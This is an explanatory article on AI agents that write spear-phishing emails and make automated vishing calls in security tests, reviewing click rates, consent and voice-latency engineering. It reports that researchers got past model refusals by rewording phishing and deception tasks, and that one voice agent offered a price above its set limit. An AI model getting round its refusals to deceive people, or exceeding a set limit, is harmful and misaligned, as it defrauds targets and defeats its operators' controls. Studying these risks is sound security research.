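# Automated social engineering by AI agents: voice and text bots in authorised security tests

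## What social engineering tests are and what AI agents change

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into giving up information, granting access or doing something else that helps an attacker. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several official definitions of the term in its glossary of security terms. The narrowest covers only attempts to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password, while wider ones add unauthorised access and fraud. Testers measure how well people withstand such attempts by playing the attacker and counting how often people comply.

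Until recently, that part needed a person. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have built attackers for these tests from language models, the systems behind chatbots. A text agent researches a target and writes or sends messages with little or no human help. An automated caller makes phone calls and speaks without a person on the line. Earlier automated callers played recordings or followed a fixed menu.

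### One call and the terms for its parts

Suppose someone phones an employee, claims to work for the company's IT contractor, and asks which remote-access software the company uses. Knowing the product narrows an attacker's search for a way in and makes the next call more believable. But the name looks harmless, and the employee may well have given it to real technicians before.

The company is the target company, and the employee is the target person. The pretext is the false identity together with the story that gives the caller a reason to ask. *Social Engineering (security)*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, uses almost the same example, someone posing as an IT support technician. Real attackers also pose as employees and call the help desk. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *‘Vishing’ Is a Growing Social Engineering Threat* relays an account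 of a criminal group, active since at least early 2022, whose callers did this and asked help desks to reset passwords and change the settings of the second login check.

Because the attempt comes by voice, it is vishing, short for voice phishing. In ordinary phishing, as NIST defines it, the attacker uses a fraudulent email or website to pose as a legitimate business or reputable person. One email from the supposed contractor to all five hundred employees would be phishing, while an email to this one employee, built around something the attacker had learned about that person, would be spear phishing. The difference is one of degree. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) separates messages based on where a person works or studies from messages that draw on the person's latest projects, interests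 and collaborators.

An attacker usually learns such details beforehand from public sources. For example, a press release might name the contractor, and a professional networking site might list the employee's duties. This research is often called open-source intelligence (OSINT).

In a contest, a flag is a listed piece of information or an action that earns points, and the name of the remote-access product could be one. Under the rules in Hackfest's *Social Engineering Village* (2026), a competition at a Canadian security conference, the judges draw up the list. Experiments and company tests more often report rates. The click-through rate is the share of people who open a link, and the disclosure rate is the share who reveal the protected information. The compliance rate is the share who do what the attacker asks or, in some studies, the share who only say they would, which is much weaker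 evidence.

### The five steps, and who had to perform them

A social engineering attack has five steps: choose a target, research it, make contact, persuade, and collect the result. Long before language models existed, software could make contact by sending bulk mail or by dialling numbers and playing a recording. It could also collect the result if the attacker only wanted a click or an entry in a web form. Doing the other three steps well took a person, who had to judge which employee would know the answer and pick out usable details from search results. The cruder alternative was to buy a list of addresses and send everyone the same message.

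Above all, a person had to do the talking, because a recording can't answer when the employee asks which contractor the caller works for. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe the change in general terms in *LLM agents security duality*, a survey of LLM agents in security: earlier agents relied on predefined rules and adapted poorly, whereas agents built on language models can handle situations nobody programmed them for.

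Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* that vishing calls were reputed to succeed more often than emails but were harder to scale, because each call needed a human speaker, while a program could email thousands of people. They built ViKing, an automated caller, to remove this limit. Spear phishing also depended on people, though to a lesser extent. Heiding and colleagues report that several studies from the year before theirs found that AI-written messages matched those of human experts only with human help.

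Both papers have "fully automated" in their titles, yet neither system performed all five steps in its experiment.

| Step | In the example | Before language models | Text agent of Heiding and colleagues | Automated caller of Figueiredo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose | Pick an employee who will know | A person, or a bought list | Volunteers signed up | Volunteers signed up |
| Research | Find the contractor's name | A person | Software | The operator supplied a profile, here only a name |
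| Make contact | Place the call | Software or a person | Software | Software |
| Persuade | Give a reason, answer questions | A person, or one fixed text | Software, in a single email | Software, in live conversation |
| Collect | Note the product name | Software for clicks, a person for speech | Software logged clicks | Software was to report the answer |

The text agent also started with help. Volunteers had stated their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, which Heiding and colleagues say made it easy to find the right person even behind a common name. Human experts had written the instructions the agent used to compose its emails. People also wrote the identities that ViKing used. So the two studies measure how well software carries out the middle of an attack. Neither tested whether it can start with only a company's name, find the one employee worth calling and come back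 with the answer.

### Why the question has become pressing

Telephone calls are now among the most common ways into a company. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that voice phishing began 11% of the intrusions investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Only the exploitation of software flaws began more, at 32%. Email phishing began 6%, down from 14% in 2024, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which notes that automated defences have far more trouble with a live exchange than with an email. The callers in these cases were people, as far as Mandiant describes them, and Kutscher writes that the firm does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Automated callers are worth measuring now because voice phishing already works well but has been limited by a shortage of labour, which software may supply.

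The 11% figure covers only investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For break-ins to cloud services, SecurityWeek puts voice phishing at 23%, the largest share of any route. Mandiant also sees only the companies that call it in, which are not a random sample.

Other counts show the same trend, but their figures are hard to compare. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between October 2024 and November 2025, drawn from almost a hundred contributors. It attributes 16% of them to phishing and 6% to pretexting. Verizon's pretexting category often involves voice but also includes email and text messages, so the 6% does not measure phone calls alone. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) gives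 growth rates instead of shares. The security company detected 134% more vishing intrusions in 2025 than in 2024, and twice as many in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025.

In *IR trends Q3 2026*, the most recent count, Johnson (2026) reports that slightly over a third of the cases Cisco's incident responders handled between July and September involved phishing, including both emails and calls, down from more than half in the previous quarter. Johnson adds that many attackers phoned victims posing as the IT desk and persuaded them to allow remote access through a legitimate support tool. These calls resemble the contractor's call in the example, but the request is bolder.

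### Four settings for a test

Testers can stage the contractor's call in four settings. The settings differ in who gives permission and whom the test deceives, so a rate measured in one does not apply to another.

In an experiment with recruited volunteers, a university's ethics board approves the plan and the participants agree to take part, but the researchers deceive them about some of what will happen. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They did not mention phishing, or that they would record who clicked a link, and they explained everything afterwards. Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 240 people through an online platform, from users who had said they were willing to join studies involving deception. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls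 without knowing that the caller was software. These participants also received a full explanation afterwards. This arrangement protects people well but makes the test less realistic. Volunteers lose nothing by reading an invented password off a sheet, so they may be less guarded than a real secretary. They may also be more guarded, because some groups were told to watch out.

In a public contest, a contestant phones a real employee at work and deceives them, usually in front of an audience. The organiser gives permission for the call. At Hackfest, contestants propose the target companies, which must be Canadian and have no tie to the contestants. The rules limit what callers may ask and whom they may impersonate, but include no step for asking the company's permission.

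In a commissioned test, a company's management gives testers permission to deceive its staff. Mandiant recommends that organisations let red teams (testers who imitate real attackers) try live social engineering on them, and time how long their security staff take to notice and respond. A test may therefore measure the organisation's response as much as individual mistakes. When tests do count mistakes, the rates can be low. Across 35 simulated campaigns by voice, text message and similar channels, Verizon found a median "click" rate 40% higher than by email. Keepnet (2026), a vendor that supplied some of the data, gives the two rates as 2% and 1.4%.

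A laboratory evaluation measures what a model can do, often before its release. The developer or an outside institute decides to run it. The "employee" is typically another program or a member of the test team, so no one is fooled and no one outside the laboratory gets a call. Heiding and colleagues cite an October 2024 White House memorandum on the need for better evaluations of models' ability to conduct phishing and other cyberattacks. A weakness of these evaluations is that a simulated employee does not risk losing a job and cannot check with a colleague at the next desk.

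### Three meanings of "authorised"

People who run any of these tests may call them authorised, which can mean that the organiser, the employer or the person contacted has given permission. Permission from one does not imply permission from another.

Who has agreed to the contractor's call depends on which kind of test it is. If it is a contest entry, the organiser has approved it, but neither the company nor the employee need have agreed to anything. If it is a commissioned test, the employer has agreed. The employee may know that the company runs such tests, but has not consented to this call and might well object to it. Only in the volunteer experiment has the person who answers agreed to take part, and even that consent can be limited. The participants who expected marketing emails had consented to something milder than what they received, although those who had signed up for deception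 studies had at least accepted that somebody might mislead them. If the caller uses an existing firm's name, the call also involves the real IT contractor, a fourth party that all three meanings leave out.

Permission for a test covers only certain people, systems, methods and times, which together make up its scope. An employer that allows calls to office telephones during working hours has not allowed a call to an employee's private mobile in the evening, even if the caller, pretext and question are the same.

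## How text agents research a person and write to them, and how often people click

If the attacker in the contractor example used a text agent, the employee would get an email instead of a call. The agent would look the employee up online, summarise what it found, write a message based on that summary, send it and log whether the employee clicked. Two trials with real recipients describe such agents in enough detail to follow these stages. Heiding and colleagues ran the first in 2024 with 101 volunteers. In the second, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, 2026).

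### From a name or an address to a logged click

The agent first collects public information about the target. Heiding and colleagues gave their agent a name, an affiliation and a field of study. It searched the web until it had enough material, usually from two to five sources such as personal or workplace websites. Czybik and colleagues gave theirs only an email address, and it read the text of the top five search results. Only 4,010 of the 7,741 employees (52%) in that study had public information tied to their address, so the researchers could send the rest only generic phishing.

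A language model then picks out the passages about the target and turns them into a profile covering the person's interests, projects and colleagues. The main danger is confusing people with similar names. Heiding and colleagues graded their agent's profiles themselves and rated 88% correct and sufficient, 8% about the right person but thin, and 4% (two of about 51) about somebody else. The agent of Czybik and colleagues had less information to work with and sometimes blended people with similar names, but they did not count how often. Neither team reports how many facts were out of date, although an old staff page can easily stay online after the person has left the job.

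Next, a model receives the profile, a false sender and writing instructions, and writes a short email with a link unique to the recipient, for a few cents. At the German university, most of these emails were invitations to conferences, seminars or collaborations. A person read every email before it was sent and removed four as inappropriate, so even this agent had some supervision. Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues openly asked for a phishing email, but the team easily got round the refusals because a phishing email and a genuine invitation can have the same wording.

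Emails fail to arrive when an address is dead or a filter blocks the message. In the German trial, 10.5% of the emails never arrived. The spam filter could not block any, because the university had put the sending server on its list of trusted senders. However, the researchers report that the university's defences flagged only one of 3,949 emails when exposed to the attacks. Heiding and colleagues had no exemption from filtering. In their pilot tests, filters blocked several of the ordinary spam messages meant for the control group, and the researchers reworded or dropped these until the remaining text got through. Filters blocked none of the agent's emails. Both trials therefore measure how people react to emails that reach their inbox. An attacker who sends crude spam would lose many messages before anyone saw them.

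Finally, a server records each visit to a personal link and shows the visitor an explanation or a survey instead of the malicious page a criminal would use. Heiding and colleagues built their tool to use these records to improve later emails, but they do not report testing whether this raises the click-through rate.

### The trial with 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues randomly assigned their volunteers to four groups. The control group got a reworked spam message about a research workshop. The second group got an invitation to join research projects, which the researchers, as phishing experts, had written by hand. For the third group, the agent wrote and sent the emails alone, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model from Anthropic. The fourth group's emails came from the same agent, but two researchers checked them first. They corrected the profile in 8% of cases and the text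 in 48%, mostly by changing a word or two.

The click-through rate was 12% for the control emails, 54% for both the experts and the agent, and 56% for the agent with human help. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rates and the same 88% figure for accurate profiles. It also gives unrounded rates, so readers can work out how many people clicked.

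| Emails | Clicked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 11.5% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54.2% | 35% to 72% |
| Agent alone | 14 of 26 | 53.8% | 35% to 71% |
| Agent with human help | 14 of 25 | 56.0% | 37% to 73% |

(In one passage the paper gives the agent alone 25 emails and the assisted agent 26, but only the reverse fits the rates.)

The intervals are wide because the groups are small. For the agent alone, 14 of 26 people clicked, a share of 0.538. The standard error is √(0.538 × 0.462 ÷ 26), about 0.098, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 35% to 73%. The table uses Wilson's method, which is more reliable for small groups and puts the upper end at 71%. Any true rate within that range is reasonably compatible with the 14 clicks observed.

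Heiding and colleagues write that the agent performed "on par" with human experts, and the two click rates were only 0.3 percentage points apart. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 28 points in the experts' favour to 27 points in the agent's. The trial detected no difference, but it could easily have missed one. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 54% and 44%. To show that the agent and the experts are equal for practical purposes, they would first have to choose a difference too small to matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within that margin in either direction. Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect, and they found one when they compared the agent with the control emails, where the agent's click rate was 42 points higher, with an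 interval of about 20 to 65.

The experts' result is also a weaker benchmark than it seems. All 24 people in that group got the same email, which had to appeal to students of any subject, while the agent wrote to each person separately. In 11 of the 24 emails, a formatting error turned the last few lines into one large link. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended (38%). The difference could be chance, as Heiding and colleagues point out, but only 13 people's results show how well the experts' email worked without the error.

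Some direct evidence suggests that the research on each person helped. In the survey afterwards, about 40% of respondents in the two agent groups wrote that personal details had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. Suspicious respondents most often mentioned the sender.

In the 2024 version, only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity, which meant clicking or claiming the $5 reward within a week. Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the others may not check their email regularly, in which case the click rates among people who do would be higher. But the rate among these 60 is bound to be high, because a click itself counted as activity, while someone who read the email, distrusted it and forgot about the reward would count as inactive.

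### Did the models improve between 2023 and 2024?

Heiding had already run a similar trial with a partly different team and 112 participants. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with emails that people wrote using a set of rules for credible and relevant messages, and with combinations of the two. In their summary of the results, Czybik and colleagues give click rates of up to 44% for the GPT-4 emails and up to 79% for the human ones.

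A year later the gap had closed, mostly because the human emails did worse. The human rate was 25 points lower than in 2023, while the model's rate was only 10 points higher. The recipients and the emails had also changed, so the two trials can't show how much of the shift came from better models.

The researchers' own grading of the emails is clearer evidence that the models improved. They would have sent 71% of the agent's 2024 emails unchanged, but only 25% of those from 2023. The 2023 sample may have been very small, though, since all its percentages are multiples of 25, as they would be with just four emails. The journal version at one point compares the 88% figure for accurate profiles with the same 25%, but the 25% describes the text of emails, and the paper has no 2023 figure for profiles.

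### Trials with thousands of employees

Other researchers soon tested far more people, but usually sent everyone the same message. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) examines emails that seem to come from inside the recipient's organisation. Czybik and colleagues report that the study covered 9,129 people at a university and that the model's emails could match those written by humans. They also cite a 2025 study by Weinz and colleagues of 36,699 people in several organisations, where click rates passed 30%, particularly in the smaller companies. None of these emails drew on research about the individual recipient.

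Czybik and colleagues tested what that research adds. Some employees got a generic phishing email, either a password-reset message written by a person or a survey invitation written by a model. Others got personalised emails from the agent. For another 100 employees, a senior researcher with phishing expertise did the agent's job by hand, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. All employees were warned about the phishing exercise a week before the first emails went out.

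The agent's emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 24.2% for the researcher's personalised emails. Generic emails had a click rate of 4.1% when written by a human and 3.7% when written by a model. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate.

That overstates the effect, because the groups were not alike. The agent could write only to people with public information, whereas most recipients of generic emails had none, and people with none clicked on generic emails less often than people with some. A fairer comparison uses the 600 people with public information who were sent generic emails. They clicked on 32 of the 547 emails delivered (5.9%), compared with 330 of the agent's 3,177 (10.4%; the published 10.0% is the share of emails sent). The agent's click rate was therefore a little less than twice as high. A gap of that size is very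 unlikely to be due to chance, but the subject matter might account for part of it, since a conference invitation may tempt people more than a password reset, whoever receives it.

The agent did clearly worse than the human researcher. The 95% interval is 17% to 34% for the researcher's emails and about 9% to 11% for the agent's. The researcher wrote to each person individually, which the experts in the 2024 trial had not done, and the agent was probably weaker than the one in that trial. These differences may explain why the two trials seem to conflict. For privacy reasons, Czybik and colleagues ran small, freely available models on their own machines. When they tried a commercial chatbot on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles. Newer models have since overtaken those in both trials, so neither trial establishes how a current agent would compare with a skilled person.

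Czybik and colleagues split recipients into three groups by the length of the profile the agent had of them. The groups with short and medium profiles clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of the emails, but the group with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%. The researchers attribute this to the model paraphrasing the longer profiles and drifting off the subject, which made the emails less concrete. Their measurements point only slightly that way. The typical email reused 17% of the profile's words in the group with long profiles and 18% in the other two, a difference that seems too small to explain half the click rate.

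People with a long public record clicked on generic emails about as often as the others did (10 of 183, against 22 of 364), which suggests that they are not simply more careful, although these numbers are small. Possibly, well-known academics get so many real invitations that they quickly notice a slightly wrong one, but the trial did not test this.

### The Reuters test with older volunteers

In 2025 the news agency Reuters worked with Heiding to test phishing emails on older Americans. Reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work (Reuters, republished by Carrier Management, 2025). Nobody researched the recipients, so this did not test a text agent. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) gives the results for the 108 volunteers, who came from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club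 in California and had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each got one to three messages.

Twelve volunteers clicked, or 11% (95% interval 6% to 18%). The click rate per email was 4.5% across 268 emails. This is slightly lower than the comparison figure the article cites from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients found that 5.8% of their simulated phishing emails succeeded. Comparing Proofpoint's per-email rate with the 11% would wrongly suggest that the older volunteers were about twice as easy to fool as office workers.

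The trial had no control group and no emails written by people, so it cannot show whether the chatbots' writing made any difference. The results also cannot be used to rank the chatbots, because Meta's wrote 91 of the emails and Anthropic's only 22, and the article includes a warning against comparing them. One of the twelve, a retired physician of 85, had clicked on an offer of discounts for seniors. He told Reuters that he didn't really need a discount, and he could not explain why he had clicked.

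### What a click measures

Heiding and Lermen call these twelve people "compromised", but they had only opened a link. A criminal usually needs them to do more, such as type a password into a fake page. Malloy and Tegawende (2026) note in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* that a click alone often does not compromise a system, because security software checks links and prevents automatic downloads.

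Their study deals with that next step, the fake page. They gave 40 models that can write and run code a picture of a website and asked each to copy it, using five differently worded requests that disguised the purpose. The paper lists results for 37 models. In 82 of their 185 attempts, the code ran and showed a page without any correction. Sixteen models never managed this, often because they used the programming environment badly. Two of the 16 refused the task, although the paper reports earlier that no model did.

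Few of the copied pages were close to the original. Malloy and Tegawende compared them pixel by pixel and scored each model relative to the best one, which was set at 100%. Three OpenAI models scored above 90%, a fourth scored 54%, and no other model scored above 31%. No potential victims saw the pages, so it is unknown how many people would have entered a password.

There is also no good estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to a loss. Heiding and colleagues found none in the literature, so they borrowed figures from online marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of visitors buy something, depending on the industry. If phishing worked the same way, a click-through rate of 54% would mean losses for between 0.3% and 4% of recipients.

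Some clicks may not be mistakes, since people open links in plausible invitations every day. None of these trials sent real invitations to a comparable group, so it's unclear how much of the 54% was misplaced trust and how much was ordinary use of email. Curiosity may explain other clicks. It was the strongest motive in the German trial's survey of people who received the agent's emails, though only about a dozen of them answered.

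Not clicking is just as ambiguous. The employee may have recognised the email as fake and warned the security team, been on holiday, or replied instead. In the contractor example, an employee could reveal the name of the remote-access software in a one-line reply, and a test that counts only clicks would record this as a success for the company.

Some researchers ask people to assess messages instead of measuring clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had participants rate emails because the researchers judged it ethically problematic to send them to the people they were aimed at. In *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), Francia, Taylor and colleagues had willing targets rank text messages that GPT-4 and human authors had written for them. These ratings and rankings help compare messages, but they don't predict how many people would click, because someone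 who has to judge a message reads it more carefully than someone clearing an inbox.

### What recruitment does to the rate

Volunteers may click more than other people. Those in the 2024 trial had just told the researchers their field of work and expected marketing emails based on it, so a message about their research roughly matched what they had agreed to receive. They were also mostly students and researchers, who were likely to be interested in an offer of research work.

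But volunteers may also be more careful. Heiding and Lermen think their volunteers were, because they knew the study was about emails and got several messages within a few days. The German employees had not volunteered, but they had been warned, and Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more without a warning.

The agent's click rate was about five times as high in one trial as in the other, 54% against 10%, but the trials differed in their recipients, warnings, models and starting information, so we can't tell what caused the gap. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups within one trial are safer, because recruitment and warnings affect all the groups alike.

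## How an automated caller holds a telephone conversation

A text agent can spend a minute on an email without the recipient noticing. On the telephone, the employee in the contractor example expects a reply within about a second, and may then interrupt it, ask something unexpected or go quiet while looking for a piece of paper. ViKing, the automated caller from Lisbon, handles this with a chain of general-purpose services, each doing one job. *Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) is the final version of its makers' 2024 paper.

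### What the operator supplies

The operator gives ViKing four inputs for each call: a telephone number, a profile of the target, a goal and a persona. The profile contains details that make the call more convincing, and the goal is the information to obtain. The persona is the pretext, and includes the caller's name, tone and background story. For the contractor's call, the operator would enter the employee's number and name, set the name of the remote-access software as the goal, and choose a technician from the IT contractor as the persona. The language model can draw on the background story when the employee asks an unexpected question. The model refused when the researchers openly told it to deceive people, so they reworded the task.

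Each time the employee speaks, ViKing sends the model all these instructions again, together with the conversation so far, which helps keep the replies consistent. Figueiredo and colleagues had to balance quality against speed when they chose the model, because poor or slow replies arouse suspicion. They chose GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. They faced the same trade-off with the voice, since more realistic speech takes longer to produce.

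### One exchange, step by step

An automated caller must first establish that a person has answered. Of the answered outgoing calls that *FEND* (2026) analyses, 51.9% did not reach a live person, and 6.9% reached another AI system. Testers need to exclude such calls when calculating a disclosure rate. Figueiredo and colleagues rejected 20 participants who had let an answering machine take a call.

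Suppose that the employee has answered, the caller has introduced itself as a technician, and the employee asks which company it is calling from. ViKing then goes through six steps:

1. The telephone service passes the employee's voice to ViKing as a stream of sound.
2. A speech recogniser trained on telephone calls turns the sound into text while the employee is still talking.
3. The recogniser also detects when the employee has finished. ViKing then stops listening.
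4. ViKing adds the question to the conversation so far and sends everything to the language model, which starts to write a reply.
5. As soon as the model has produced a complete word, ViKing forwards it to a speech synthesiser, which turns text into a voice.
6. The telephone service plays the sound to the employee as it arrives. When the reply is over, ViKing starts listening again.

ViKing takes strict turns because its language model needs a complete question before it can begin. Its speech recogniser is off while ViKing speaks, so if the employee interrupts a reply with "hang on, who?", the words never reach the model.

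### How the call ends

The language model also controls when the call ends. The researchers instructed it to include a fixed marker in its text once it had the information or the person seemed unwilling to help. A simple check between the model and the synthesiser ends the call when the marker appears. In early trials the model kept pressing people for the answer, which made calls long and expensive, so the researchers told it to give up sooner. They also limited each call in the main experiment to ten minutes. The average call lasted two minutes and 40 seconds.

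This rule affects what the experiment measured. Figueiredo and colleagues report that the software hung up on 48 of the 240 participants because they put the caller off, for example by suggesting a colleague or an email to the company's general address. A human attacker might have asked for the colleague's number. The model also can't check whether an answer is true, and three participants deliberately gave a false one. The researchers therefore read the transcripts of the malicious calls and compared the answers with the information they had supplied.

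### A budget for the silence

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ten languages in which the most common gap between turns was 0 to 200 milliseconds. Listeners can reply this quickly because they plan their reply while the other person is still talking. A chain like ViKing's starts on its reply only after the person has finished, so designers allow a longer gap. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets a target of about one second, on the grounds that shorter delays still feel fluid.

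The table shows how a chained caller could meet that target. The figures are round numbers for illustration, in milliseconds.

| Stage | With streaming | Without streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Wait to be sure the person has finished | 300 | 300 |
| Complete the transcript | 150 | 150 |
| Language model | 300 (first words) | 800 (whole reply) |
| Speech synthesis | 150 (first sound) | 400 (whole recording) |
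| Telephone line | 100 | 100 |
| Silence the employee hears | 1,000 | 1,750 |

With streaming, each part passes on its output piece by piece, so the employee hears the start of a sentence while the model is still writing the end. This saves 750 milliseconds in this example and more in longer replies, because the first word takes about the same time to arrive however long the reply is.

Other stages can overlap too. A recogniser can complete the transcript during the 300 milliseconds the system waits to see whether the person has finished speaking, which would cut the total to 850 milliseconds. In the two chained agents that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested, the recogniser finished before the wait ended in more than 99% of replies. One of the two also let the language model start drafting a reply before the system had decided that the speaker was done, at the risk of having to discard the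 draft.

The figures of 800 and 400 milliseconds in the right-hand column come from *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a tutorial from the software company Salesforce by Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026). They estimate that streaming cuts the delay from 1,600 to 900 milliseconds, and they measured a delay of 755 milliseconds in their own system. That measurement includes 296 milliseconds for the model's first words, 143 to complete a sentence and 316 to generate the speech, but it leaves out speech recognition. The system also waits for 700 milliseconds of silence before it treats a speaker as finished, so a person talking to it would probably wait about a second and a half for a reply.

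### How long people wait in practice

ViKing took longer to reply than the allotted time. Its average delay per call was 2.1 seconds or less in three-quarters of the calls, and participants heard silence while they waited.

Response times varied widely in August 2025 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, where teams in a contest used automated callers to phone real companies. *Hacking the Human Voice*, by DirectDefense, the security company whose team won, gives a response time of under 800 milliseconds for the team's chained system. In *Vishing*, the journalist Wintermeyer, who was in the audience, writes that processing often took several seconds and that delay was the contest's biggest problem. Some teams covered the gaps with filler sounds or an excuse at the start of the call.

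DirectDefense does not explain when it started and stopped timing, which makes a big difference to the result. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, measures from the end of the caller's speech to the start of the agent's. Software that times its own responses often starts later, once it has detected that the person has stopped speaking, and stops earlier, when the sound leaves the system.

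Popoca Moran and colleagues measured how much of the listener's wait is missing from an agent's own delay figure. They work for a freight company that wants to negotiate prices by telephone, and they compared three voice agents in 77 calls each. A program played the other side of the negotiation from the same set of recordings in every call and timed the silence as a listener would hear it. The two chained agents logged median delays of 2.37 and 2.42 seconds, but the silence lasted 2.62 seconds for one and 3.09 for the other, mainly because the slower agent's sound had to travel to a distant server and back. If DirectDefense's 800 milliseconds is also an internal figure, the people its software called waited longer than that.

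Many of the replies in that comparison were slow because the agent had to consult a pricing tool, which added about a second. A caller like ViKing only talks, so the replies without a tool are a better guide to its speed. Without the tool, the chained agents took 1.8 and 2.1 seconds to reply. The language model needed almost 700 milliseconds to begin, more than twice what the budget allows. These calls did not go over the telephone network, which would have added more delay.

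### Models that take in and produce speech directly

A chain loses information as well as time. If the recogniser transcribes a reply as "okay", the language model receives only the word, with no indication of whether the employee sounded cheerful or suspicious. Uberti and Malkani (2026), engineers at OpenAI, describe in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* how the company moved away from chains in two stages. It first built models that take in and produce sound without turning everything into text in between. These kept the tone of voice and answered faster, but still relied on a small separate program, a turn detector, to detect when the person had finished speaking. If the detector triggers too early, the software cuts the person off, and if it triggers too late, the reply feels slow.

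OpenAI's newer model, GPT-Live, does not pass sound through such a detector. It listens and speaks at the same time, which engineers call full-duplex. OpenAI writes that the model can say "mhmm" while someone is talking or stay quiet while the person thinks. It passes harder questions to a second, more capable model and can keep talking while it waits for the answer.

Full-duplex models became practical for telephone calls during 2026. In March, Qiu and colleagues wrote that every voice agent in commercial use was a chained system. In September, OpenAI opened its full-duplex model to outside developers, with support for telephone calls (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). By November, *μ-Bench* (2026) listed five commercial full-duplex models and eight with public weights, which people can run on their own machines. The two designs are also starting to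 merge. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a chained system designed to listen while it speaks.

GPT-Live, the third agent in the freight company's comparison, was not clearly faster than a chained agent. The listener waited a median of 2.44 seconds for its answer, only 0.17 seconds less than for the quicker chained agent, and the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. OpenAI advertises a delay of 0.8 seconds, which matches the time the model itself took, but passing the sound and the answer through the network and OpenAI's service added about 1.4 seconds. GPT-Live did make its first sound, often a short filler, almost half a second before the quicker chained agent.

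The agents differed more in how accurately they recognised speech. GPT-Live got 1.5% of the words wrong, compared with 6.0% and 4.9% for the chained agents. For sums of money, the error rate was 2.9%, compared with about 13% for the chained agents. An attacker usually wants a number, a name or a password, and one wrong character can make the answer useless. Popoca Moran and colleagues attribute the chained agents' errors to the speech recogniser that both used, so a better one might close much of the gap. Their recordings came from a single speaker with a good microphone.

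Chains help testers because the reply exists as text before anyone hears it, so ordinary code can check and block it, just as ViKing's code looks for the marker that ends the call. A model that speaks while it waits for another program can say something that the program would have rejected. In one call, GPT-Live offered 24,000 pesos although the limit was 21,000 and the pricing tool had already rejected the amounts the model tried.

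### What goes wrong, and in which part

Participants, journalists and researchers have described much the same faults in different automated callers. Most of these faults have a likely source in the caller's chain of components, though outsiders can rarely prove which component failed.

| What the person notices | Likely source | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Long pauses | Every stage, especially turn detection and the language model | The delays add up |
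| The caller talks over them | Turn detection | The software treats a pause as the end of the answer |
| The same question again | Turn detection, speech recognition or the language model | The answer arrives cut short or garbled, or the model ignores it |
| "Uh-huh" counts as an answer | Handling of interruptions | The software treats a sign of attention as a full turn |
| An insult or an invented fact | Language model | The synthesiser speaks whatever text it receives |
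| Long speeches | Language model | The model does not keep its replies short |

ViKing had particular trouble detecting the end of a turn when people spelled something out. People pause irregularly between the characters of a password, and ViKing often mistook a pause for the end of the answer, replied too early and then needed the whole answer again. This happened in 45 of the 720 calls. In the calls that asked for a password, it was associated with more failed attempts. One participant noticed that ViKing also started talking whenever the line went quiet while they were looking something up.

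Newer chained agents handle ordinary pauses better. The faster of the two that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested split the other speaker's sentences 513 times, but it joined the pieces before replying, and the two voices overlapped only once in 77 calls. The other agent waited up to two and a half seconds before 31% of its replies because it predicted that the speaker might not have finished. The researchers did not test how either agent handles a spelled-out password.

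Short acknowledgements remain difficult. When the program said "uh-huh" or "ok" while a chained agent was talking, the agent stopped in 47 of 50 cases. It then treated the acknowledgement as an answer in 15 of those 47, against one in 19 for GPT-Live. In five of the 30 chained calls in this part of the test, the agent recorded a deal right after the program said "ok" over it. In one of those calls, the agent's log contained its whole planned reply, including a request for confirmation, although the agent had stopped after the first few words. The language model therefore treated the "ok" as an answer to a request that the other side had never heard.

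Mistaking a listener's murmur for an answer could also inflate a disclosure rate. Suppose the contractor's automated caller starts to ask whether the company uses a certain product, and the employee says "uh-huh" just to show attention. The software might report that the employee confirmed it. Testers would notice the mistake if they scored the call from a recording, but not if they relied on the software's report.

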